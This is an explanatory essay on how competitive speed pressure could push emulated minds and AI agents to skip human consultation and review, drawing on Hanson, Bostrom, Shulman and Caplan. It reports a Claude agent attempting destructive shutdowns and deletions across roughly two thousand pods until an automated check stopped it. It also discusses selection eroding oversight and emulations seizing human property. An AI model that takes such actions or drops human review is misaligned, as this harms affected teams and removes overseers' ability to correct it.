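# Emulated minds and fast AI agents under the same pressure to skip human review

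## Why would a fast mind stop asking people?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a human mind on a computer. An emulation would be a program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. AI agents, which are already in daily use, are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, towards a goal. Emulations would be made in a completely different way from agents, but agents already do many tasks much faster than people, and emulations might one day do the same. A mind that fast loses time whenever it stops to ask a person something. Where rivals compete on speed, those that ask less have an advantage, which this report calls "speed pressure".

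### The emulation and the agent

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described emulation as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that, when run on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind them.

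Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model can pick up the writer's style and opinions. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, though, and it will most likely make one up, where an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary simply holds too little information to pin down the brain that wrote it. An emulation is therefore the clearest case of a human-derived mind, meaning one whose workings come from a human brain instead of from training on data. (This is a matter of degree, since today's AI models learn largely from human writing.)

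Sandberg and Bostrom also suppose that the builders would need a very complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but would not need to understand the brain as a whole. If that is right, the builders could run a copy of someone who always checks with colleagues before doing anything drastic, without knowing what in the brain produces the checking.

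All of this is a long way off. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (2026) presented the newest milestone, a map of the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells as having a fully proofread reconstruction. Researchers would also have to turn a wiring map into a running mind. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the nearest attempt so far, from 2024, in which researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. They had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, and the model ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten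 hours. Schons still thinks a human brain running on a computer is likely within the next few decades. For now, the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* puts a full synapse-level map of a human brain far beyond technical and economic feasibility. There are only estimates of how fast a finished emulation would run.

Researchers can measure how people use AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent by its tools, much as above, and draws on millions of interactions with the company's own models. Most of the detail comes from Claude Code, its agent for writing software. A later Anthropic report found that on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects with signs of coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. It also reported that the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week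 with the tool.

### Asking, and being checked

Consultation and human review can both make a fast mind wait for a person. In consultation, the mind stops to ask biological humans for information, a choice or consent. In human review, a person checks an action before it takes effect, whether or not the mind asked. A junior doctor who phones a consultant at night is consulting, while a pharmacy that holds every prescription until a second person has signed it is imposing review, however confident the doctor feels.

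Claude Code both consults users and has them review its actions. Its reasons for pausing fit the definition of consultation well. In Anthropic's sample, 35% of the agent's own stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, 12% were to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Human review is a separate mechanism. At the time of that study, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn this requirement off and did so more often as they gained experience.

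The distinction between consultation and review matters because different parties can end them. A mind can stop consulting people on its own, by guessing where it used to ask, but review usually ends because an owner, a user or a regulator decides that it should. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sorts agents by the role left to the user, has separate levels for the user as consultant and the user as approver. It also treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still have orders to consult before every step. Being fast therefore doesn't force a mind to stop asking, though it changes how much the mind loses by waiting for an answer.

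### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a task takes T hours at human speed and needs n consultations, each with a delay of L hours before a human answers. A mind with speedup k, meaning that it does the same work k times faster than a biological human, delivers the result after

T/k + nL hours.

The first term shrinks as the mind gets faster. The second does not, because it depends on the people. A mind that skips the consultations delivers after T/k hours, so skipping makes delivery faster by a factor of

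1 + knL/T.

Take a task of 40 hours, an ordinary working week, with four consultations that each take two hours to come back.

| Speedup k | Delivery with consultation | Delivery without | Gain from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 hours | 40 hours | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 12 hours | 4 hours | 3 times |
| 100 | 8.4 hours | 24 minutes | 21 times |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. They show that as workers speed up, the same four questions to the same people go from a small part of the delivery time to nearly all of it. A worker who never asks anyone is only a bit quicker than a colleague who does at human speed, but at a speedup of 100 the colleague can hardly compete. The calculation is the same if the delay comes from human review, with n as the number of approvals.

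The formula closely resembles Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies that law to people working with AI. If some fraction of a job has to run in sequence, adding processors can never speed up the whole job by more than one divided by that fraction. In the example, a human who consults others spends eight of 48 hours waiting, or one sixth of the total. A mind that keeps consulting can therefore never finish more than six times faster than that human, however fast it thinks. Increasing its thinking speed from 10 to 100 times the human's only raises its overall speedup from 4 to about 5.7. The same hardware improvement makes a mind that has stopped asking finish ten times faster.

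Liang's model gives a reason to doubt that better minds will need to ask so rarely that the problem goes away. It treats a task as a long series of decisions, some fraction of which are novel, meaning the AI cannot reliably predict what the human wants. As long as that fraction is above zero, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. A better agent lowers the proportion, but the effort still grows with the task. So n rises along with T, and asking does not become a smaller part of longer tasks. Liang acknowledges how much of this follows from the assumptions, and thinks the model is most likely to fail if the agent learns during the task. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is consistent with the model so far.

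### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures delivery time, which is only one of the things that waiting affects. While a mind waits for an answer, its operator can pause it or give it another task, so much less computing time is lost than calendar time. Pausing an emulation would also spare it the experience of waiting. At a speedup of 100, a two-hour delay would otherwise last more than eight days in subjective time.

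Doing other work does not bring the first answer any sooner, however, and can delay it. Osmani makes this point in *The Orchestration Tax is You* about programmers who run many agents at once. The agents work in parallel, but whatever needs real judgement joins a single queue for one person's attention. In the example above, a mind with a speedup of 100 that moved on to a new task at every pause would get through about 20 such tasks in an eight-hour day and send out 80 questions. If each took a person 15 minutes to answer, that would be 20 hours of work, and L would soon rise above two hours.

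Skipping review saves eight hours at every speedup in the table, even though the ratio grows. A customer who wants the job by Friday may not care whether it arrives on Monday morning or Monday evening, so there is hardly any speed pressure. The ratio matters where being first matters, as in trading or a race to release a product, or where delivery time limits how much work a supplier can take on. Real gains may also be far from 21. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains the company's move from human approval of each action to an automated check, reports about 25% more finished code changes among business users who had adopted it, though early adopters may well differ from other users.

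### Mistakes, and who pays for them

A mind that stops asking people questions will get some things wrong, and small error rates add up over a long task. Liang gives the standard calculation: if each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step task comes out right only 36.6% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 0.6%. To keep each stretch of work between checks at least 80% reliable, a person would have to check every 22 steps in the first case and every four in the second. Agents catch some of their own errors, so the checks can be further apart.

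Skipping human review benefits the decider when the time saved is worth more than the decider's share of the expected loss. The decider might be the owner of an AI agent, its user, or an emulation working on its own account. Suppose the eight hours saved are worth $100 each, or $800 in total, and going without the four answers adds a 5% chance of a $40,000 mistake, an expected loss of $2,000. An owner who bears the whole loss should let the mind ask. An owner who bears only a quarter of it, with customers or strangers bearing the rest, compares $800 with $500 and tells the mind to go ahead without asking. On average, the owner is then $300 better off, but everyone together, including the owner, is $1,200 worse off.

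Greater speed also favors skipping review, because a mind loses more working time with each hour it waits. If a rival can do a hundred hours' work while a mind waits one hour for a reply, the mind falls far behind, but the possible mistake is no bigger than before.

During a long session inside Anthropic, a Claude agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped it. Without any check, the user would have avoided a brief interruption, but if the jobs belonged to other teams, those teams would have borne the loss.

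### How a habit can disappear without anyone dropping it

The habit of asking people can also become rare through selection, without any individual mind changing. In biology, selection is a change in what is common because some variants leave more copies than others. Here it covers minds that people copy, hire or adopt. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives what *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of what selection requires. The first requirement is variation, meaning that some minds ask more than others. If every mind asked equally often, selection could not make asking rarer. The variants must also differ in success, and there must be inheritance, so that new minds resemble the ones they came from.

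Lewontin's conditions for natural selection can be met by cultural inheritance as well as genes, so a company copying a rival's settings counts as inheritance. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more food than they can eat, their proportions will still change if one divides faster. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans (2023)* applied the same conditions to AI agents, which vary in their algorithms and data, descend from earlier versions, and spread if they are accurate, cheap or good at preserving themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023)* described strong pressures to hand control to AI systems and reduce human oversight of them.

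We can use the figures from the table to estimate how fast minds that skip consultation could spread. Suppose one mind in a hundred skips it, and in each round people adopt each type in proportion to its speed of delivery alone. After five rounds, the skippers make up about 2.5% of the population with a gain of 1.2, and 71% with a gain of 3. With a gain of 21, they pass 80% after two rounds. Real buyers also care about mistakes, at least those that they can see and that harm them, so this is close to a worst case.

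Some people see emulations as a safer way to build powerful intelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* notes that an emulation would probably have motives similar to those of the original brain, but that it is unclear whether they would last in such a strange environment. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as very powerful because it thinks fast, and as disconnected from humanity, yet still mostly aligned, meaning that its goals would mostly fit with human ones.

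If competition would reward emulations that stop consulting biological humans, just as it rewards AI agents that run without human review, does that weaken the case that human-derived minds are the safer route? Or would values from a human brain hold up better under that pressure than values from training?

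## Why have human-derived minds been thought the safer route?

Much of the argument for emulation as the safer route goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which compared it with building AI from scratch. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists three possible advantages: people have a better idea of how a brain performs, an emulation would inherit human values, and the change to a world with superhuman minds might be slower. Bostrom had doubts about all of them. The slower change is a matter of timing and has little to do with how an emulation would behave. Other writers have built on the rest, and the case now comes to four claims:

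- An emulation would have human values, because it is a copy of a human (inheritance).
- It would stay open to correction by the people its actions affect, because it understands people and belongs among them (answerability).
- People already know how to judge and predict other people (familiarity).
- Developers could copy people they trust and have the copies do safety work quickly (trusted copies).

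### Which claims depend on consultation?

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) makes the boldest claim about inheritance, that an emulation would begin as an exact replica of a person, with the same memories, personality and values. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) explained that this would save designers the work of finding out how to give an AI built from scratch any chosen values at all, and then how to specify concepts like fairness or happiness in a form it can understand. A copied brain would already contain compassion, to the extent that the original person had it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) extends the point about inheritance from values to intentions and styles of reasoning.

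A faithful emulation would inherit the motives of the person it copied whether or not it consulted anyone, so a copy of a kind doctor would start out kind. But this claim is only about how an emulation begins. Bostrom uses the term augmentation for taking a mind that already has good motives and making it smarter. *Superintelligence 14* contrasts this with designing good motives from scratch, but even with augmentation it expects only that emulations will have human desires "at least at the start".

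Answerability is not among Bostrom's three advantages. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) comes closest to it, saying that emulations should be able to reason about humans, and humans about them. It also suggests that emulations could inherit cooperation and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think and want. These abilities help a mind guess when people would object to a plan, but to find out that a guess is wrong, it has to hear from the people concerned and care what they say. Biological people get a good deal of this correction from family, colleagues and neighbours without asking for it. An emulation living mostly among other fast minds would get much less, so it would need to keep consulting people to remain answerable.

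Familiarity with an emulation depends only partly on regular contact with it. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address pressing problems, argues that long experience with human intelligence might make emulations easier to understand than other AI, and so make unintended behaviour easier to prevent. Eth adds that psychology and psychiatry could help to screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. Much of that screening could happen before the emulation starts work, and even before the scan, since a 50-year-old candidate has decades of conduct to examine. But people also judge each other by keeping in touch. A manager notices over several conversations that a colleague has become careless or bitter. If an emulation seldom speaks to biological humans, they can't notice changes this way, and their knowledge of the original person goes out of date.

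Bostrom objects that AI built from scratch will probably end up more powerful than any emulation, so developing emulations first would mean two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replies that the arrival of emulations would be much milder than the arrival of that AI, and that trusted copies of intelligent and ethical people would be the best team to prepare for the AI. They could think faster than biological researchers and give much more feedback to an AI that was learning human values. If even they couldn't build a safe AI, biological humans would be less likely to succeed.

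This team's main advantage is its speed, and it would lose much of that if it had to consult people often. People would have to trust the copies to work alone for long stretches, so the choice of whom to copy is very important. Eth expects that most people would rather upload someone more ethical than themselves than someone less ethical. But early scans would probably destroy the brain, so the volunteers might be people who are unusually willing to take risks. Eth also concedes that if a market in emulated labour developed, profitability would presumably affect who gets copied much more than ethics would.

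### From faithful copy to trained agent

These claims are strongest for a perfect copy of a suitable person. Other minds draw less on humans, and can be roughly ranked by how human-derived they are.

| Kind of mind | What comes from people | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful emulation | One person's whole brain, including the way it learns | The hardware and the surroundings |
| Edited emulation | The brain as it was before the edits | Changes meant to improve its work |
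| Gap-filled emulation | The parts of the brain that researchers could measure | Trained parts that stand in for the rest |
| Language model | Patterns in the writing of a great many people | The network and its method of learning |
| Agent trained on task reward | The language model underneath | Habits that scored well on tasks |

The order isn't strict. A heavily edited emulation could be less human than one with a small trained patch.

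Eth argues that an AI's expected safety follows a J-shaped curve as the AI becomes more like a human brain. Greater resemblance makes an AI messier and harder to align with values its designers have chosen, which lowers safety along the whole curve. But when the resemblance is very close, the AI also inherits human values, and safety rises steeply. Neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular brain, is at the curve's lowest point. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly warns that such an AI may lack the safeguards of an exact copy. Eth's curve illustrates his argument and isn't based on data, but the argument is reasonable.

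Language models have no obvious place on that curve, because they imitate what people write rather than how brains work. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. To do this well, it has to pick up how people of many kinds, real and fictional, speak and behave. Its developers then train it to respond consistently as one character, usually a helpful assistant. Eth's problem of specifying fairness now looks less daunting than it did in 2017, because a model trained this way can explain what most people would find unfair about a contract without being given a definition of fairness.

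Knowing what people value is different from valuing it, however. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* calls language models "a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know", but thinks human kindness comes from innate drives. In the commenter's view, these drives depend on a few thousand small and dissimilar groups of neurons, while the cortex (the brain's outer layer) runs something more like one general learning method. If so, researchers could reproduce human learning without reproducing human kindness. The commenter estimates that researchers characterize only about ten of these groups a year, so finishing at that rate would take centuries.

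### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Anyone building an emulation would be tempted to train the parts they could not measure. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, describes the largest gaps. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, but they know much less about how connections strengthen, weaken, form and vanish over minutes to weeks. Microscopes fine enough to show every synapse destroy the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapses change in an intact brain from one day to the next.

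*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that each gap in an emulation that researchers fill by training weakens the reason for trusting the result. If they can't work out how some set of neurons learns, they might put in a trainable component and adjust it until the whole system performs well. But many mechanisms other than the human one could perform well, and it is much easier to train a component to be useful than to train it to be human, or good. The post describes a hypothetical emulation that is just like a person for 30 seconds but then slowly diverges because it learns in a way no human does. A faithful copy would by default be about as well aligned as the person, but a patched one would have no such default, and a short test might not reveal the difference.

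Training a language model on task reward raises the same worry. The score depends on whether the agent finished the job, so the agent can earn it with habits it never learned from people. A gap-filled emulation and a reward-trained agent are therefore more alike than their origins suggest, since both combine human material with whatever training happened to favour.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes an experiment that bears on how much a partial copy of a brain preserves, though it used small artificial networks. The researchers trained a "teacher" network to resist inputs altered to fool it, then trained "student" networks on ordinary inputs only. With the smallest training set, students that learned just the right answers scored 45% on altered inputs, while students that also had to match the teacher's internal activity scored 62%. Matching the activity had passed on some of the teacher's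 resistance that learning the answers alone had not. Students trained directly on altered inputs did better still, at 68%, but developers can train for a property directly only when they can define and score it, which is much harder to do for compassion. Copying internal activity also has a limit. In a similar test with images, noise in the recorded activity shrank the benefit and eventually removed it, and real brain recordings are noisy.

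Eth worries less about imperfect copies, because brains tolerate small disturbances. The memo's evidence suggests that this is true of only some parts of a brain. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Learning and mood are more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and a poor night's sleep disrupts memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore be coherent and recognizable, yet change over time like someone on a long course of the wrong drug. Researchers are also most likely to have to fill in those rules, which would govern how the emulation's values develop after the scan. Inheriting a human's values already offers the least assurance about that later development, and errors in the filled-in rules could weaken it further.

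Builders might not wait until they can make a faithful copy, either, because they could sell the services of a cruder one long before then. *Superintelligence 27* notes that a copy might need higher fidelity to preserve human values than to do economically useful work. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom predicted that a cruder technique would come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind". *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions copies that are humanlike at some tasks and alien in other ways.

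### Would a perfect copy be more trustworthy than an AI system?

The 2026 memo argues that even a perfect emulation may not deserve more trust than an AI system. Its reasons are that researchers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model than inside a person, and that by the time emulations exist, developers will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI. It isn't obvious that humans are as trustworthy as the resulting systems, and even less obvious that a person would stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. The memo also argues against augmenting humans as a path to safe superintelligence. If a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, making that person much smarter could alter it far more, and the effects would probably be harder to interpret than changes to a system whose architecture the developers control.

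Other writers had already questioned whether human values are desirable. 80,000 Hours points out that people can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* says an emulation might inherit traits such as aggression and power-seeking. Choosing carefully whom to emulate would help, but a person's record comes from a life with limited power and no ability to make copies of themselves. *AGI Safety Literature Review* suggests that an emulated brain may be less moral than the original because its surroundings and abilities differ.

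An emulation would also be software, so its operators could record the activity of every simulated neuron. This only partly answers the memo, because if the builders had copied a brain without understanding it, a complete recording would not show them what the mind intends. Researchers who study language models have much the same difficulty, but they can test and retrain their systems as often as they like, whereas anyone who tested an emulation harshly would be doing it to a person.

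*NeuroAI for AI Safety* replies more convincingly that emulations only have to be safer than the alternatives, not safe in absolute terms. Those alternatives have changed since Bostrom wrote. One of his objections to the familiarity claim was that designers could carefully build an AI that people would understand. In the 2014 article he hoped for an AI built from mathematical first principles, with theorems about how it would behave. He thought less of methods that rely on raw computing power, because they could succeed without anyone fully understanding the result. Today's language models come from very large amounts of computing and data, and researchers have to investigate afterwards how they work. They are close to the kind of AI he hoped to avoid, and emulations compare better with them than with the AI he preferred.

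The memo's point about inspection and testing is still a good objection to the argument from familiarity, because it concerns what people can find out about each kind of mind. It is a weaker objection to the argument from inheritance. Good tests can show how an AI system behaves in situations its testers thought of, but inheritance was supposed to provide sensible behaviour in situations they didn't think of. There would be some reason to expect that from a faithful copy of a good person, at least early on.

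### Could the research do harm before it succeeds?

A different objection is to the research itself, even if a finished emulation might be safe. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* holds that a true emulation would probably be worth the risk, given the danger from other AI. But it argues that scientists will solve the easier parts first, including some that make human brains powerful, such as methods of learning. AI developers could use these long before anyone had assembled the parts that make people decent. On this view, solving almost the whole problem would be excellent, but solving between 5% and 95% of it would do harm by speeding up AI, and a research programme is much more likely to end up in that range.

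Bostrom had expected the same spillover into neuromorphic AI. The post discusses two ways to avoid it. One is secrecy, but a project large enough to succeed would employ too many people to keep its methods secret for years. The other is to copy a brain without learning any principles that others could use. The commenter who wrote about innate drives agrees that this is impractical, noting that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating each transistor in the chip.

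Defenders of the research reply that some of it helps emulation or safety much more than it helps AI. Eth argues that better nanoscale probes, which record from inside living brains, would favour emulation because it needs an enormous amount of detail, while neuromorphic AI needs concepts. The commenter makes a similar case for wiring maps, which could show which groups of neurons matter most for drives like compassion. AI developers don't need that information to make their systems more capable, so they are unlikely to discover it on their own. The post's author accepts that some such projects may be good, but doubts that funders can tell which ones. People who set out to do safety research have sped up AI before, and their backers did not foresee it.

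How much harm to expect depends partly on how far the research gets. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring forward AI of broadly human ability by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress and the field already spends far more than that. The post's author also has the impression that AI researchers have so far taken few ideas from the brain, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out. A modest grant will probably change little either way, but a project big enough to have a real chance of producing an emulation would also have a real chance of producing the dangerous parts first.

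## Would emulations really stop consulting biological humans?

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the economics of emulations in more detail than anyone else, and most arguments about competition between emulations start from his work.

### From cheap copies to subsistence wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined scientists learning to copy human brains before they could write equally capable software. Work that needs a human mind would then still be valuable, and an emulation could do it. Unlike a child, a copy of a trained adult could start work at once.

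Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on what it could earn. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow money to buy its own hardware, provided its wages would cover the repayments. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one lowers the going rate, and the copying stops only when the rate reaches the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Most lawyers might refuse to be copied, but a few willing ones could supply the whole market. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

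In *The Age of Em* (an "em" is an emulation), Hanson (2016) estimates that almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware once companies had scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He expects most of the wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original person.

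Hanson also expects the economy to double about every month, mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. As evidence, he cites a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long to make, the printer could reproduce itself in a week. If that half took ten times as long, it could do so in five weeks. In a 2016 review for the website Econlib, fellow economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". Caplan expects planning rules and scarce resources to hold growth back. Biological humans would also have to do any essential job that emulations did badly, and they would do it at their usual pace.

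This dispute affects how much emulations would gain by acting faster. If Hanson is right, the rest of the economy grows 64-fold in the six months a planning office takes to approve a factory. If Caplan is right, the slowest steps limit how fast everyone can go, and an emulation that skipped a question to a human would often still have to wait for something else.

### How fast would they run?

In *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An hour of an emulation's own time therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range, so owners can choose the speed that suits the work. According to the book's *Introduction*, the typical emulation runs at nearly 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, emulations up to about 15 kilometres apart could talk without noticing a delay, so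 a whole city could work together. The jobs of slower emulations would change before their careers ended.

Managers and programmers would run faster than other workers. A fast enough manager could meet every team in a firm in turn and remember the details of all their work. Emulations that talk to each other a lot benefit from thinking at the same rate, so speeds would also cluster, with each cluster about eight times faster than the one below.

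In his 1994 essay, Hanson expected the first emulations to gain little from running very fast, because most of their colleagues would be human and most physical processes would suit human reaction speeds. He has also said that emulations who often talk with humans would run near human speed. But as emulations became more common, groups of them could settle on a faster standard. Two emulations running at different speeds could still have a normal conversation if the slower one moved briefly to faster hardware, which a biological brain can't do.

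In Hanson's scenario, biological humans have left the workforce by the time most emulations run 1,000 times faster than humans do. The humans live comfortably on their investments, far from the emulations' cities.

### The step Hanson doesn't take

It is reasonable to infer from Hanson's scenario that emulations would stop consulting biological humans, though he doesn't claim this himself. Biological humans would no longer be colleagues, so emulations would seldom need to ask them how to do a job, and they would also be a small part of the market. Replying to a reader of Caplan's review, Hanson described an economy that mostly produces what emulations need to exist, such as computers, energy and cooling, so few products would depend on what biological humans wanted.

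People would still own a great deal, and owners can insist on being consulted. Another reader asked whether humans wouldn't control the emulations from the start. Hanson answered that control isn't always easy, and gave the example of stockholders trying to control public companies today.

Peter McCluskey states the missing step most directly, in a comment on a post by Caplan (2016). If a human owner checked on the workers once a day, an ordinary emulated worker would go three or four years of its own time between checks, about as long as sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The fastest managers would do something like millennia of work in that time. McCluskey expected a company under substantial human control to be too static to compete with one whose managers had more discretion. He offers no model or data, but if Hanson is right about speeds, it is hard to see how such an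 owner could keep up.

"Stop" may still be too strong. In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson points out that cultures stayed integrated when messages took weeks to arrive. To an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a biological human, a two-hour wait for an answer would feel like 83 days, comparable to sending a letter by sailing ship. Merchants and colonial governors who lived with such delays wrote home about important matters but had to settle most things on the spot. Emulations might likewise consult people about a few large decisions and hardly ever about ordinary ones.

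Ordinary consultation would be even harder in the working life Hanson describes. He expects short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most of the work. An emulation splits off a spur for one task, and the spur ends or retires when the task is done, often after about an hour of its own time. At 1,000 times human speed, that hour lasts 3.6 seconds, so the spur would be gone before a person had finished reading its question. But the original emulation could ask the question first and then make a million spurs that all remembered the answer. Repeated work would then need far fewer consultations, though copying would help much less with new situations, where nobody knows the question in advance.

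### When falling slightly behind is fatal

In *The Age of Em*, wages are close to the cost of hardware. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, concluded that the emulations that survive in such a market would be those who let others copy and delete them freely.

People's output varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. An employer could save an emulation's mind when it is at its best and run a fresh copy for each short task. Deleting the copy afterwards would free the hardware for the next one. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. An employer could also improve training by teaching thousands of copies in different ways, keeping the best and deleting the rest. Emulations that objected to deletion could offer neither advantage.

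At subsistence wages, even a small advantage can determine which emulations exist. Suppose an emulation earns $100 a day and pays all of it in rent for its hardware. A rival lineage that gets 10% more work out of the same machine can offer $110. The first emulation can't match that, so it loses the machine. In a richer economy, a worker with the same disadvantage would just earn somewhat less.

Risky changes to minds would spread for the same reason. Developers could alter an emulation's software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. If a productive change also carried some risk of insanity or of altered values, lineages that accepted the risk would outcompete those that didn't. A government could ban the practice, but if economies doubled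 in weeks, a country that allowed it might soon dominate one that had banned it.

Shulman doesn't discuss consulting biological humans, but both parts of the argument apply to it. Profitable alterations to emulations might make them less willing to ask humans, and a law requiring them to ask would be under the same pressure from abroad.

Shulman expected the winners to be "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, arguing that ordinary contracts and property rights could secure most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before copying that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer earn enough to cover its costs. Getting large numbers of minds to share values takes a lot of resources, and replacing every worker with copies of one central mind would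 lose what each had learned on its own job. Hanson noted that species and human organizations achieve much closer loyalty in small groups than in large ones.

This is a good reply to the prediction that a few superorganisms would take over. But it does little to relieve the pressure on each emulation, because in Hanson's version too, a copy that can't pay for its hardware ends. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, doubts that copies would accept this so calmly, since each would be a fully aware person. But the reviewer also recognizes that a rebel could do little with only the computing time its task required.

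According to Shulman's summary, Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" warned that such competition among emulations, if unrestrained, could largely remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. *Superintelligence 18*, a guide to the part of Bostrom's later book that returns to the subject, explains that minds that earn more replace minds that earn less, and in the long run the most effective earners may not be conscious or have experiences worth having. Evolution produced consciousness and worthwhile experiences under past conditions, and they might not survive under new ones.

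Consulting biological humans looks more vulnerable than happiness. Happiness may help someone work well, but asking a human for consent earns nothing from a customer who doesn't care about it. Hanson is more optimistic about how much of the human mind would last, because he thinks brains are too complex to redesign thoroughly. He therefore considers emulations unlikely to lose whole capacities and expects the features that support social life to last longest. But he also expects some inclinations to weaken, such as those toward art, sex and parenting. The wish to consult humans is also an inclination, so it might weaken too, and a sociable emulation could find company among other emulations.

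### Would employers choose obedient minds?

All of this treats emulations as people who make their own decisions, but Caplan thinks they would have little chance to. Biological humans would decide which brains to copy, and in the Econlib review he asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Caplan (2016) argues that this makes commercial sense because owners don't have to spend anything on forcing docile workers to obey. Employers could also run a few dozen test copies under extreme incentives to see what a mind could do, then demand the same of every other copy.

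In a later summary on Econlib, Caplan concludes that biological humans would stay in charge of politics and business if emulations were like this. If emulations were more like ordinary people, he expects they would do terrible things to the first generation of humans they met. In his earlier review, he calculated that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the risk would be about 40% per human year, because so many generations would pass in that time.

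In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that productive people are the best guide to what productive emulations would be like, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He asked Caplan for research showing that docile workers do best in modern jobs. In a later post, *Caplan Debate Status*, he reported that no one had offered any. He also pointed out that the first scans would be fatal, so the people scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless someone killed people to scan them.

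Hanson has the better evidence about which workers are productive today, but it comes from workers who can quit, and Caplan's emulations couldn't. If Caplan is right, an emulation's owner would decide whether it consulted humans, and the emulation's own wish to consult them would count for little. An owner facing competition would often tell it to stop, just as the owner of an AI agent might. The emulation's obedience to its owner therefore wouldn't protect other humans who had an interest in the outcome.

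Obedience also works only when there are orders to follow. McCluskey doubted that owners would know their workers as well as Caplan supposes, except where tasks changed little over long stretches of the workers' subjective time. A docile emulation that receives one message every three years must use its own judgement in between. It is unlikely to revolt, but it could still make a well-meant mistake.

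### Testing the speed premise

These arguments depend heavily on a speedup of about 1,000 times. The sceptical memo from 2026 suggests a much lower figure for early emulations. Its figures are rough, and an AI model helped write it, drafting most of the appendices behind the calculations.

The memo's central estimate is that one emulation running at human speed would need about 20,000 H100-class AI chips, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. Most of the chips are needed for their memory, because a brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses and the computer has to store the state of each one even when it is inactive.

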